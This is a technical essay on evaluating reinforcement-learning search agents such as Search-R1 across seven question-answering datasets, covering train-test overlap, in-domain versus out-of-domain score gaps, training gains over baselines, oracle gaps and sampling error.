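An out-of-domain test is supposed to contain new questions, but some of the seven datasets share sources. The clearest case is MuSiQue, whose questions chain together simpler ones that Trivedi and colleagues took from Natural Questions, SQuAD, the English part of MLQA, T-REx and Zero-Shot RE. An agent trained on Natural Questions may therefore have already been rewarded for answering one of the simpler questions within a MuSiQue test question.

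Suppose "When did Napoleon occupy Vienna?" had come from the training part of Natural Questions. An agent that had learned the answer, 1805, would find the MuSiQue question easier because it wouldn't need to search for the last step, but it would still have to work out from the question that the city is Vienna.

About 86% of the questions in the open version of Natural Questions are training questions, and the rest are development and test questions. If MuSiQue drew evenly from a similar pool, about 86% of the links it took from Natural Questions would be training questions for Search-R1 and ZeroSearch. The effect on scores depends on how many of MuSiQue's links came from Natural Questions and how much the agents remember.

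One of MuSiQue's filters should reduce this problem. Trivedi and colleagues trained models to answer the opening question of each chain without its passage, then removed the roughly one quarter of opening questions that the models could mostly get right. But they did not apply this filter directly to the later questions in each chain, and their models were much smaller than today's search agents, which can remember more.

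MuSiQue also has strict rules against leakage between its own splits. A training question may not share a single-hop question, the answer to one, or its supporting paragraph with any development or test question. These rules don't cover the original Natural Questions, which anyone can still train on. The guarantee that training and test questions have no single-hop questions in common therefore applies to ReSearch, for which MuSiQue is in-domain, but not to Search-R1, for which it is out-of-domain.

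R1-Searcher and CAFE have a stronger case for treating MuSiQue as out-of-domain, because neither HotpotQA nor 2WikiMultiHopQA is among its sources. But 2WikiMultiHopQA and PopQA both draw on Wikidata, so the same fact could still appear in both a two-hop training question and a single-hop test question for CAFE.

A dataset's test set can overlap heavily with its own training set. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) measured this overlap for Natural Questions and TriviaQA in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. They first counted the test questions with at least one accepted answer that also appears as an answer in the training set. Annotators then looked for paraphrases of 1,000 test questions from each dataset among training questions with similar answers.

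| Dataset | Answer also in training set | Question also in training set, in other words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% |

TriviaQA has an average of 13.7 accepted answers per question, compared with 1.2 for Natural Questions. A shared answer is therefore more likely on TriviaQA. In a sample of 100 repeated question pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, one test question is "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

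Systems of the time scored much higher on these repeats. On Natural Questions, the dense passage retrieval system had an exact match of 69.4% on repeated questions, 34.6% on new questions with a familiar answer, and 19.3% on new questions with a new answer. A program that looked up the most similar training question and returned its answer scored 26.7% on the whole test set. Part of the drop may be because questions with new answers are harder. Lewis and colleagues point out that fewer of them have common answers, such as countries and well-known people.

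Those percentages can't be applied to search agents. The older systems learned directly from the gold answers, while Search-R1 learns from a reward based only on whether its own answer matched, so it probably memorises fewer answers. Still, in-domain scores on these two datasets partly measure performance on questions the agent has effectively seen before.

None of the papers on these eight agents reports how many questions in one of the seven datasets repeat a question from another. A basic check would be easy for MuSiQue, because the dataset stores the single-hop questions used to build each multi-hop question. A program could look these up in the training set of Natural Questions and score the affected test questions separately. Finding paraphrases would require human readers, as it did for Lewis and colleagues.

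### What the starting model had already read

"Out-of-domain" means only that the agent's reinforcement learning did not use questions from that dataset. The starting model had already been trained on an enormous amount of internet text. All seven datasets and the Wikipedia pages behind them were public before the release of Qwen2.5, the starting model for most of these agents, so that earlier training may have included the out-of-domain questions or the pages that answer them.

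Zheng and colleagues filtered their training questions to reduce this risk, but they don't describe filtering their test questions. The filter also doesn't distinguish between a model that had read the dataset and one that had only learned the fact from Wikipedia. In both cases, the agent may be able to answer from memory.

Li and colleagues deal with this in their test set, FictionalHot, by replacing real people and things with invented ones. They had GPT-5 make the replacements in a 10% sample of questions from the seven datasets and write a Wikipedia-style document for each new question, then added these documents to the 2018 corpus. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answering without a search tool had an exact match of 0.1% on these questions. However, the questions keep the reasoning structure of the originals, some of which came from datasets that Li and colleagues also used for training.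 FictionalHot therefore tests new facts in largely familiar kinds of question, unlike a standard out-of-domain set, which more or less tests familiar facts in new kinds of question.

### Whether a new dataset is still a real change

One could object that this standard is too strict. The questions people type into Google are very different from those a program generates by chaining database facts, so an agent that has learned to handle only the first kind should struggle with the second. Even if some facts in a chain overlap with the training data, the agent still has to combine them.

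An experiment by Song and colleagues supports this reply. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA alone, on 2WikiMultiHopQA alone, and on both. The table gives the cover-match scores.

| Training questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | 59.2 | 54.3 | 50.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.5 | 47.5 | 32.8 |
| Both | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 |

Training on one set of Wikipedia-based multi-hop questions rather than another changed the Bamboogle score by 17.6 points, or 22 of its 125 questions. Such a large difference would be surprising if the datasets were interchangeable. The comparison is limited because the table gives one result for each training set, and the mixture may have helped partly by supplying more questions.

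The same results show that training in-domain does not always produce a higher score. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent trained only on HotpotQA (out-of-domain) did better than the agent trained only on 2WikiMultiHopQA (in-domain). Its lead on exact match was small, 46.7% to 45.0%. Song and colleagues suspect that 2WikiMultiHopQA's questions are too uniform and that the in-domain agent overfitted to them, since it earned higher rewards in training but did worse on the tests.

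A change in the number of hops is also a real change, but it affects the difficulty as well as the kind of question. Trivedi and colleagues use a simple model in which an agent that gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, completes *k* steps with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* at 0.8, that limit is 64% for two steps and 41% for four, so an agent whose skill carried over perfectly would still score lower on the longer chains.

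The reply is therefore right about question wording and structure, but it doesn't justify broader claims, such as Zheng and colleagues' description of their results on MuSiQue, Bamboogle and PopQA as generalisation to "novel domains". DeepResearcher was trained on single-hop and multi-hop questions from four other datasets, and the three new datasets also contain general-knowledge questions in English with short answers. Good scores on them are evidence that it can handle new styles of question, but little evidence of how well it would handle medical records, legal research or questions that need a page of explanation.

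## What the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores shows

Papers on search agents often treat good out-of-domain scores as evidence of a general ability, as Chen and colleagues do for ReSearch. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent scores well on datasets whose questions it did not train on.
2. Without the training, it would have scored lower on them.
3. The training raised those scores by improving how the agent searches, rather than how it words its answers or how well it recalls facts.
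4. The improvement does not depend on which questions the agent trained on.

A table of in-domain and out-of-domain scores provides direct evidence about only the first premise. Search-R1 is a good agent for testing the other premises because Jin and colleagues give every baseline's score on every dataset at three model sizes. The group averages and differences below are not in their paper but are calculated from its scores.

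### The score gap

The score gap is an agent's average in-domain score minus its average out-of-domain score. The best 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent averages 0.457 exact match on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which supplied its training questions, and 0.421 on the other five datasets. The gap is only 0.036, so almost everything the agent learned seems to have carried over.

The baselines show why this is a mistake. Single-pass retrieval gives an untrained model the results of one search, while Search-o1 and IRCoT prompt it to search as it reasons.

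| Method (7B) | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Other five datasets | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct answering, no search | 0.159 | 0.190 | −0.031 |
| IRCoT | 0.179 | 0.245 | −0.066 |
| Search-o1 | 0.169 | 0.221 | −0.052 |
| Single-pass retrieval | 0.324 | 0.296 | 0.028 |
| Search-R1, from the base model | 0.457 | 0.421 | 0.036 |
| Search-R1, from the instruction-tuned model | 0.382 | 0.387 | −0.006 |

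(Differences are rounded after subtraction.) Single-pass retrieval has a gap of 0.028 without any training, so most of Search-R1's gap reflects how hard the two groups of questions are for a model with this search tool. The relation is exact:

agent's score gap = baseline's score gap + (average in-domain gain − average out-of-domain gain)

For the best Search-R1 agent, this is 0.036 = 0.028 + 0.007, allowing for rounding. Only the 0.007 has anything to do with training.

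Difficulty varies far more within the out-of-domain group than between the groups. The agent's highest score, 0.638 on TriviaQA, and its lowest, 0.196 on MuSiQue, are both on datasets it didn't train on. The score gap would have been −0.021 if Jin and colleagues had left out MuSiQue, and 0.090 if they had left out TriviaQA instead. The same agent could therefore appear to do better or much worse on unfamiliar datasets, depending on which ones the paper included.

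A small gap isn't necessarily good, either. The Search-R1 agent that started from the instruction-tuned model has almost no gap, but it scores lower on both groups than the agent that started from the base model. *ProRetrieval* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from a different search task, in which a 4-billion-parameter model was trained to write short programs that search a product catalogue. Before training, the model put a correct product first for 11.7% of ordinary test queries and 11.3% of queries that people had written to differ from the training data. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 80.9% and 78.3%, so the gap grew from 0.4 to 2.6 points even though the model did much better on both. The paper cites gaps of under three points as a sign of strong generalisation, but the untrained model also had a gap that small, and it could barely do the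 task. The paper's better evidence is the gain that reinforcement learning added to an earlier stage of training, which was 12.9 points on ordinary queries and 10.0 on the unfamiliar ones.

### Gains over an untrained baseline

A training gain is the trained agent's score minus a baseline's score on the same dataset. Because both scores come from the same questions, the dataset's difficulty largely cancels out. The table shows the gains of the best 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent over single-pass retrieval. The last column divides each gain by the share of questions the baseline got wrong, since a baseline that scores 0.585 leaves less room for improvement than one that scores 0.058.

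| Dataset | In training? | Single-pass retrieval | Search-R1 | Training gain | Gain as share of baseline's errors |
|---|:---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | yes | 0.349 | 0.480 | 0.131 | 20% |
| HotpotQA | yes | 0.299 | 0.433 | 0.134 | 19% |
| TriviaQA | no | 0.585 | 0.638 | 0.053 | 13% |
| PopQA | no | 0.392 | 0.457 | 0.065 | 11% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | no | 0.235 | 0.382 | 0.147 | 19% |
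| MuSiQue | no | 0.058 | 0.196 | 0.138 | 15% |
| Bamboogle | no | 0.208 | 0.432 | 0.224 | 28% |

The agent gained on every dataset, by an average of 0.133 in-domain and 0.125 out-of-domain. These gains are much better evidence that training helped on unfamiliar datasets than the score gap was.

The gains depend more on the number of hops than on whether the agent trained on the dataset. They average 0.083 on the three single-hop datasets and 0.161 on the four multi-hop ones. The pattern is clearer for the 3-billion-parameter agent that started from the instruction-tuned model. It gained essentially nothing on the single-hop datasets, and on Natural Questions, which it had trained on, it scored 0.007 below the baseline. It gained between 0.056 and 0.184 on the multi-hop datasets.

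Part of this pattern comes from the choice of baseline. Single-pass retrieval can't use the first answer to form a second query, so any method that searches repeatedly has an advantage on multi-hop questions. Search-o1, which is also untrained but can search several times, scores 0.296 on Bamboogle. With Search-o1 as the baseline, the agent's gain on Bamboogle falls from 0.224 to 0.136. If each dataset's baseline is the best of the three untrained search methods, training still helps on all five out-of-domain datasets, but the average gain on them is 0.105, while the in-domain gain remains 0.133.

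The size of the gains also depends on the starting model. Jin and colleagues ran the untrained methods on instruction-tuned models because base models did not follow the instructions, but their best agent started from a base model. The agent that started from the instruction-tuned model allows a closer comparison. Its gains over single-pass retrieval average 0.058 in-domain and 0.091 out-of-domain, whereas the best agent gained more in-domain. The ideal baseline would be the same model with the same prompt and search tool before training, which Jin and colleagues do not report.

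Comparing in-domain and out-of-domain gains can also correct claims about generalisation that rest on out-of-domain scores alone. In a test of GRPO, Jin and colleagues found that an agent trained with one attempt per question did better on unseen datasets than one trained with five, and they credit the smaller number of attempts with better generalisation. Using one attempt instead of five raised the out-of-domain average from 0.346 to 0.403, but it raised the in-domain average slightly more, from 0.361 to 0.428, so the improvement was not specific to unseen datasets.

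### When training does not transfer

Supervised fine-tuning provides an example of failed transfer. It trains a model to reproduce given answers instead of rewarding the model's own attempts. As a baseline, Jin and colleagues applied it to the same training questions. They also used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason and answer without a search engine. The table compares both with the untrained model's direct answers.

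| Method | Size | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Other five datasets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct answering | 3B | 0.128 | 0.137 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3B | 0.218 | 0.160 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 3B | 0.214 | 0.235 |
| Direct answering | 7B | 0.159 | 0.190 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7B | 0.268 | 0.182 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 7B | 0.270 | 0.279 |
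| Direct answering | 14B | 0.208 | 0.235 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14B | 0.305 | 0.229 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 14B | 0.338 | 0.365 |

The reinforcement learning rows are for models that started from the base version. At 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning reach almost the same in-domain score, but on out-of-domain questions reinforcement learning scores 0.089 above direct answering and supervised fine-tuning scores 0.007 below it. The in-domain gain from supervised fine-tuning is 0.184 on Natural Questions but only 0.034 on HotpotQA. Memorised answers may explain some of this, since many Natural Questions test questions repeat training questions and supervised fine-tuning shows the model each gold answer directly.

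Jin and colleagues don't state whether the supervised baseline could search, but its scores suggest it couldn't. They list it separately from the retrieval methods, and at 7 billion parameters it scores 0.121 on PopQA, compared with 0.140 for direct answering and 0.392 for single-pass retrieval. The comparison therefore shows how well two ways of training a model to answer from memory carry over to out-of-domain datasets, and does not show that imitation teaches search poorly.

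In CAFE, the supervised model certainly searches. Liu and colleagues trained it only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and they also report scores for the untrained model with the same search tool, a baseline missing from Search-R1. The supervised stage used about 17,000 Kimi-K2.5 transcripts. The table gives exact match as a percentage, and the second column is an average that weights each dataset equally.

| Training stage (7B) | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average of the other six | Score gap |
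|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 44.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 37.0 | 26.1 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning with GRPO | 80.6 | 44.5 | 36.1 |
| Supervised, then the full CAFE method | 84.0 | 47.3 | 36.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 18.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but none on average on the other datasets. It raised the score on three of them and lowered it on three, with changes between −3.8 and +4.8 points. GRPO then added 17.5 points in-domain and 7.5 out-of-domain. Reinforcement learning again transferred better than supervised fine-tuning, but its out-of-domain gain was less than half its in-domain gain.

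Liu and colleagues say that CAFE's gains transfer to all six out-of-domain datasets. That is a fair description of its gains over GRPO, which are 3.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and an average of 2.8 elsewhere. It would be wrong to extend the claim to the whole training process, which added 39.2 points in-domain and 10.3 out-of-domain. An agent can probably learn a lot about 2WikiMultiHopQA's rule-based questions that doesn't help it answer other questions.

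These results do not establish that only reinforcement learning generalises. In ProRetrieval, the supervised model scored 68.0% on ordinary queries and 68.3% on unfamiliar ones, up from about 11% on each. Supervised fine-tuning may transfer when the examples teach something every query needs, such as how to write a valid search program.

### Gains without any search

Reinforcement learning without search also raised out-of-domain scores, by 0.089 at 7 billion parameters. That model couldn't search, so it must have improved in some other way. Search-R1 could have learned the same things alongside any search skill, which is a serious problem for the claim that its higher scores come from better searching.

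In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the two agents must name the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The agent without search identifies the singer as Beyoncé and answers "Houston". Search-R1 looks up the perfume, finds that the singer is Britney Spears, looks up her birthplace, and correctly answers "McComb, Mississippi". Training had taught the agent without search to put a short answer between the right tags, but couldn't supply the fact.

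Learning to give such a short answer can still raise exact-match scores a lot. When Jin and colleagues asked the untrained 7-billion-parameter model to reason before answering, its score fell from 0.134 to 0.048 on Natural Questions and from 0.408 to 0.185 on TriviaQA. The 3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.288 to 0.032 on TriviaQA. Asking a model to reason doesn't erase facts from it, so the most likely explanation is that many answers were no longer in a form the scorer accepted. Training on exact match corrects the form on all seven datasets at once, because they all expect similarly short answers. The model may also have learned to recall facts more reliably by reasoning first, and the scores don't show how much each effect contributed.

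A gain from learning an answer style carries over to another test only if that test expects the same style. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 80,000 questions about legal contracts and tested it without a search tool. Its token F1 on questions about other contracts rose from 21.66% to 38.58%, but on HotpotQA the improvement was only about 0.56%. The team attributes the gain mainly to the model learning how the legal answers were written. The model also learned a habit of ending each answer with citation codes. When the team put retrieved text in the prompt, the share of answers with correctly formatted citations fell from 89% to 8%. The small improvement on HotpotQA looked like failed transfer because its answers are not written in the legal style. Learning an answer style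 would look like successful transfer between Natural Questions and TriviaQA, because their answers are similar in style.

We can roughly estimate how much of Search-R1's score the two simpler changes could explain by taking the untrained model's direct-answer score and adding the gains from reinforcement learning without search and from single-pass retrieval without training.

| Dataset (7B) | Direct answering | Gain from training without search | Gain from retrieval without training | Sum | Search-R1 | Surplus |
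|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 0.134 | 0.163 | 0.215 | 0.512 | 0.480 | −0.032 |
| TriviaQA | 0.408 | 0.131 | 0.177 | 0.716 | 0.638 | −0.078 |
| PopQA | 0.140 | 0.062 | 0.252 | 0.454 | 0.457 | 0.003 |
| HotpotQA | 0.183 | 0.059 | 0.116 | 0.358 | 0.433 | 0.075 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.250 | 0.023 | −0.015 | 0.258 | 0.382 | 0.124 |
| MuSiQue | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.027 | 0.110 | 0.196 | 0.086 |
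| Bamboogle | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.384 | 0.432 | 0.048 |

On single-hop questions, the two simpler changes together are enough to account for the whole score. On all four multi-hop datasets, three of which are out-of-domain, Search-R1 scores higher than their sum. This is the table's best evidence that something about searching in several steps carried over to out-of-domain datasets.

The gains from retrieval and from learning the answer style may not simply add. Some questions would benefit from either change, and the sum counts those twice, which makes it too high. But learning the answer style helps more once retrieval has supplied the right fact, which would make the sum too low. If this second effect explained the surplus, a surplus should also appear on single-hop questions, where retrieval helps most. The surplus more likely comes from searching more than once. An untrained model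 can also search repeatedly, so the surplus does not show how much of that is a learned skill.

### Whether the queries improve

Examining the search results tests search skill more directly. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) did this in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*. They trained agents from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, then ran them on 2,000 unused questions from the same datasets. Each question came with a list of the documents needed to answer it. At every step of an agent's search, the team gave the original Qwen3-8B the same history and asked it to write the next query. They could then compare the two models' queries by how many of the needed documents each query found and how often it returned documents the agent had already seen.

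| Training method | Needed documents found: trained | Needed documents found: untrained | Repeated documents: trained | Repeated documents: untrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search-R1 | 37.23% | 41.73% | 4.20% | 7.87% |
| GiGPO | 49.58% | 40.00% | 10.48% | 7.64% |
| IGPO | 43.09% | 43.62% | 40.15% | 36.02% |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.76% | 42.55% | 26.51% | 8.66% |

Unlike Search-R1, the last three methods add credit for individual search steps. Only GiGPO's queries found clearly more of the needed documents than the untrained model's. Search-R1's queries found fewer than the untrained model's, but they also returned fewer repeats. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training a search agent does not necessarily make it write better queries, even for the kinds of question it trained on.

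Training may still have taught these agents something about search. An agent also has to decide when to search again, pick out the useful passage and recognise when it has enough evidence, and the comparison measures none of these skills. The untrained model also started from the trained agent's earlier steps, so it never had to complete a search on its own. But a rise in exact match isn't evidence of better queries, because exact match can rise while the queries get worse.

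### The oracle gap

The oracle gap is another measure of generalisation, which compares a model's score with that of a model given the best possible training data, on the same test. It is the score of a model trained on the test distribution, or on the test questions themselves, minus the score of a model trained on other data. A large gap would mean that the second model lacks something the first could learn from the test data.

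Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured this gap with the most extreme oracle, a model trained directly on the test questions. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 with GRPO, using three sets of mathematics problems (MATH, GSM8K and DeepScaler) and one set of multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams (HeadQA). The 7-billion-parameter results, in percent correct, are as follows.

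| Task | No training | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Oracle gap, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.04 |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.15 |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.28 |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.40 |

The paper divides each gap by the oracle's score. Across both model sizes, the resulting gaps range from −0.77% to 1.07% for reinforcement learning and from about 5% to 36% for supervised fine-tuning. HeadQA is the most informative case for reinforcement learning because training added 23 points there. The model learned nearly as much from other questions as from the test questions.

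The supervised results are a less reliable contrast. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.20% after supervised training on the test questions, lower than its score with no training. On HeadQA, the supervised oracles' scores match the untrained models' scores to two decimal places at both sizes, which looks like a copying error.

A near-zero oracle gap has two possible explanations. Training may have taught the model everything it could learn about the test distribution, so that seeing the test questions added nothing. Or reinforcement learning may be poor at memorising individual questions, because the model learns only whether each attempt was right, in which case the oracle score is a poor estimate of the upper limit. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* treats the result as a weakness of the benchmarks and argues that unseen test questions no longer reveal differences in generalisation.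 Either way, the training and test questions come from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show whether the model would do well on a different one.

The study also does not cover search. An appendix reports that the 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.85% on HotpotQA after training on the training questions and 78.05% after training on the test questions, but the appendix describes no search tool. The best Search-R1 agent of the same size scored 43.3% on HotpotQA by exact match. The study's higher scores suggest that it used an easier version of the task, perhaps with the paragraphs supplied, or a more lenient scorer.

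Another experiment in the paper is closer to an out-of-domain test. The team trained 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems, then sorted other problems into five groups by how much they differed in meaning from the training set. From the nearest group to the farthest, the 7-billion-parameter model's score changed by +7.25, +6.50, +5.00, +1.25 and −2.50 points compared with its untrained version. The 3-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.50 points is two problems, but the decline with distance is steady at both sizes. A model can therefore have almost no oracle gap on a standard test and still do worse than before on less familiar problems. The oracle-gap result and this one come from different training runs, but both use the same algorithm and starting models.

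The seven search datasets have no comparable scale of distance, only the labels "in-domain" and "out-of-domain".

### Swapping the training data

An oracle gap for search agents requires at least two agents that trained on different datasets and took the same tests. Suppose one agent trains on dataset A and another on dataset B. Let *S*(A, B) be the score after training on A and testing on B. The average advantage of having trained on the test dataset is then

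home advantage = ½ × {[*S*(A, A) − *S*(B, A)] + [*S*(B, B) − *S*(A, B)]}

Each bracket is the oracle gap on one dataset. Averaging the gaps cancels any lead that one agent has on both tests, such as one from a better training algorithm. It also cancels the difference in difficulty between the datasets.

ReSearch and Search-R1 allow a rough version of this comparison. Both report an agent that started from the 7-billion-parameter base model and searched the 2018 Wikipedia, but the two agents were trained on different datasets. The table shows each agent's gain over single-pass retrieval, using the baseline measured in the same paper.

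| Test dataset | ReSearch exact match | ReSearch gain | Search-R1 exact match | Search-R1 gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA (Search-R1 trained on it) | 40.6 | 8.7 | 43.3 | 13.4 |
| MuSiQue (ReSearch trained on it) | 21.7 | 15.5 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (neither) | 44.7 | 18.9 | 38.2 | 14.7 |
| Bamboogle (neither) | 43.2 | 22.4 | 43.2 | 22.4 |

Each agent leads on the dataset it trained on, by 2.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.1 on MuSiQue, an average home advantage of 2.4 points. For the two agents that started from the instruction-tuned model, the home advantage is only 0.6 points. Both figures are small compared with the gains of 9 to 22 points in the table, so most of the gain on each dataset apparently did not depend on training on that dataset. This supports the fourth premise for multi-hop questions about Wikipedia.

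The exact figure doesn't mean much, because the two projects also differ in reward, training algorithm, passages per query and number of training questions. Even seemingly trivial details can matter more than the in-domain advantage. When Zhao and colleagues changed only the format that the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had to use for search calls, its average exact match after training with the Search-R1 method fell from 45.2% to 39.6%.

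Song and colleagues provide a better-controlled comparison, because they trained one agent on HotpotQA alone and another on 2WikiMultiHopQA alone within the same project. The oracle gap was 8.7 points of cover match on HotpotQA and −6.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which average to a home advantage of about one point. But the agent trained on HotpotQA scored nearly eight points higher on average over the two tests, so the choice of training dataset mattered much more than whether it matched the test. An out-of-domain score can therefore be high because the training questions were good in general.

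CAFE seems to show the opposite, since training on 2WikiMultiHopQA helped far more on that dataset than on the other six. But its results don't include an agent trained the same way on another dataset, so they can't show how much of the larger gain came from training and testing on the same dataset. 2WikiMultiHopQA may have more room for improvement under that training method.

To test the effect of adding more questions without adding new sources, Zhao and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on 9,000, 15,000 or 45,000 questions from their three datasets. They repeated the smaller sets so that every agent received about the same amount of training. They kept the best saved version of each agent and concluded that more varied questions made training more stable but did not improve final performance.

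The results for the Search-R1 method fit that conclusion. With 9,000, 15,000 and 45,000 training questions, its average score on the three training datasets was 47.2%, 46.4% and 44.6%. On Bamboogle and PopQA, which supplied no training questions, it was 44.3%, 42.8% and 38.1%. Training on five times as many different questions did not improve transfer, and the drop in the out-of-domain score came mostly from Bamboogle, where a few questions can change the score. Some of the other methods were far less consistent. IGPO averaged 14.6% over all the test questions with 9,000 training questions and 39.6% with 15,000, so "comparable" overstates how similar its results were. The experiment changed the number of questions but not their source, so it can't show whether training on a fourth dataset would have helped.

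A study could test the whole argument by combining several of these comparisons. It would train separate agents from one model on equal numbers of questions from different datasets, with the same reward, algorithm, search tool and call format. It would then test all the agents on the same datasets, including at least one that none of them had trained on. The baseline would be an untrained agent with the same prompt and search tool. Repeating each training run would show whether an in-domain advantage of one or two points is larger than the variation between runs.

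The study would also need a format-only control, an agent that learns the answer format without learning to search. The easiest version is to put example questions and short answers in the untrained agent's prompt, as Kamalloo and colleagues did for InstructGPT. Another version would train the model on the same questions with the supporting passages already in the prompt, so that it practises reading and answering but never writes a query, and then give it a search tool for the test. If the control matched the fully trained agent on the unfamiliar datasets, the gain there would not come from learning to search. If it fell well short, especially on multi-hop questions, the difference between the two agents would measure transferred search skill much better than the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain scores does.

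## Sampling error, averages and copied baselines

ReSearch and Search-R1 each led by only two or three points on the dataset they had trained on. A lead that small can come from chance, because a different set of questions or a second training run would have given slightly different scores.

### The standard error of exact match

Treat a test set as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions, and let *p* be the share of the pool that the agent would match exactly. Each question scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, which gives

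standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The best 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent scores 43.2% on Bamboogle's 125 questions, with a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. Its 95% interval is therefore 34.5% to 51.9%, or 8.7 points either side of the score.

The table shows the same calculation for other test sets, using the scores that Jin and colleagues report for the same agent. The 200-question row assumes that the agent would score the same on a subset as on all of HotpotQA.

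| Test set | Questions | Exact match | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 0.432 | ±8.7 |
| HotpotQA, subset | 200 | 0.433 | ±6.9 |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 0.196 | ±1.6 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.480 | ±1.6 |
| HotpotQA, all | 7,405 | 0.433 | ±1.1 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.638 | ±0.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12,576 | 0.382 | ±0.8 |
| PopQA | 14,267 | 0.457 | ±0.8 |

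Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many questions. ARBOR's 725-question test is cheap to run on the live web, but the confidence interval for an average over its four parts would be up to 3.7 points either way.

For token F1, the standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question scores divided by √*n*. Papers rarely give that standard deviation, but a score between 0 and 1 with mean *m* has a variance of at most *m*(1 − *m*), so the exact-match formula gives an upper limit on the standard error.

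### Two agents on the same questions

Comparing two such intervals usually overstates the uncertainty about which agent is better. Both agents answer the same questions, and a hard sample lowers both scores. A paired comparison uses only the questions on which they differ. If agent A alone is right on *b* questions and agent B alone on *c*, then

A's lead = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error of the lead = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

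Suppose A gets 54 Bamboogle questions right and B gets 44, a lead of 8.0 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives an interval of ±12.1 points around that lead. If A alone is right on 14 questions and B alone on 4, the paired interval is ±6.5 points, which excludes zero. If those counts are instead 30 and 20, the lead is still 8.0 points, but the paired interval is ±11.0 points, which includes zero.

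A reader needs the per-question results to do this, and the results tables for Search-R1, ReSeek and most other agents give only averages. The averages are still enough to rule out small leads. If two agents were equally good, each question that only one of them got right would be like a coin toss. With five such questions, the same agent would get all five right 6.25% of the time. With six, this would happen 3.1% of the time. A lead of five questions or fewer therefore can't pass the usual 5% test, even if the agents agree on every other question. On Bamboogle, this means no lead below 4.8 points can pass.

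By the judge's score, DeepResearcher leads Search-R1 on HotpotQA by about seven questions out of 512. This lead would pass the same test only if Search-R1 correctly answered at most one question that DeepResearcher got wrong, which is very unlikely because the two agents searched different collections of documents.

### What the seven-dataset average weighs

Most of these papers summarise an agent by its macro-average, the plain mean of its seven dataset scores. Bamboogle has 125 questions and HotpotQA has 7,405, so one Bamboogle question counts about 59 times as much as one HotpotQA question. One more right answer on Bamboogle raises the average by 0.11 points.

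Bamboogle also contributes most of the average's sampling error, though it has only 0.24% of the questions. The Search-R1 agent in the table has a macro-average of 0.431 with an interval of about ±1.3 points, and Bamboogle accounts for about 90% of the variance behind that interval. The average of the other six datasets has an interval of ±0.5 points.

The choice of average can change which agent ranks higher. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, the Leiden study of a 0.8-billion-parameter model, reports exact match on each dataset for each training run. The table below shows two of the runs, one trained on F1 with a format floor and one trained on exact match. The last row is an average that weights each dataset by its number of questions.

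| Dataset | F1 with a floor, seed 42 | Exact match, seed 44 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Natural Questions | 0.319 | 0.343 |
| TriviaQA | 0.500 | 0.524 |
| PopQA | 0.335 | 0.383 |
| HotpotQA | 0.311 | 0.315 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.313 | 0.283 |
| MuSiQue | 0.117 | 0.110 |
| Bamboogle | 0.360 | 0.264 |
| Macro-average | 0.322 | 0.318 |
| Question-weighted average | 0.351 | 0.364 |

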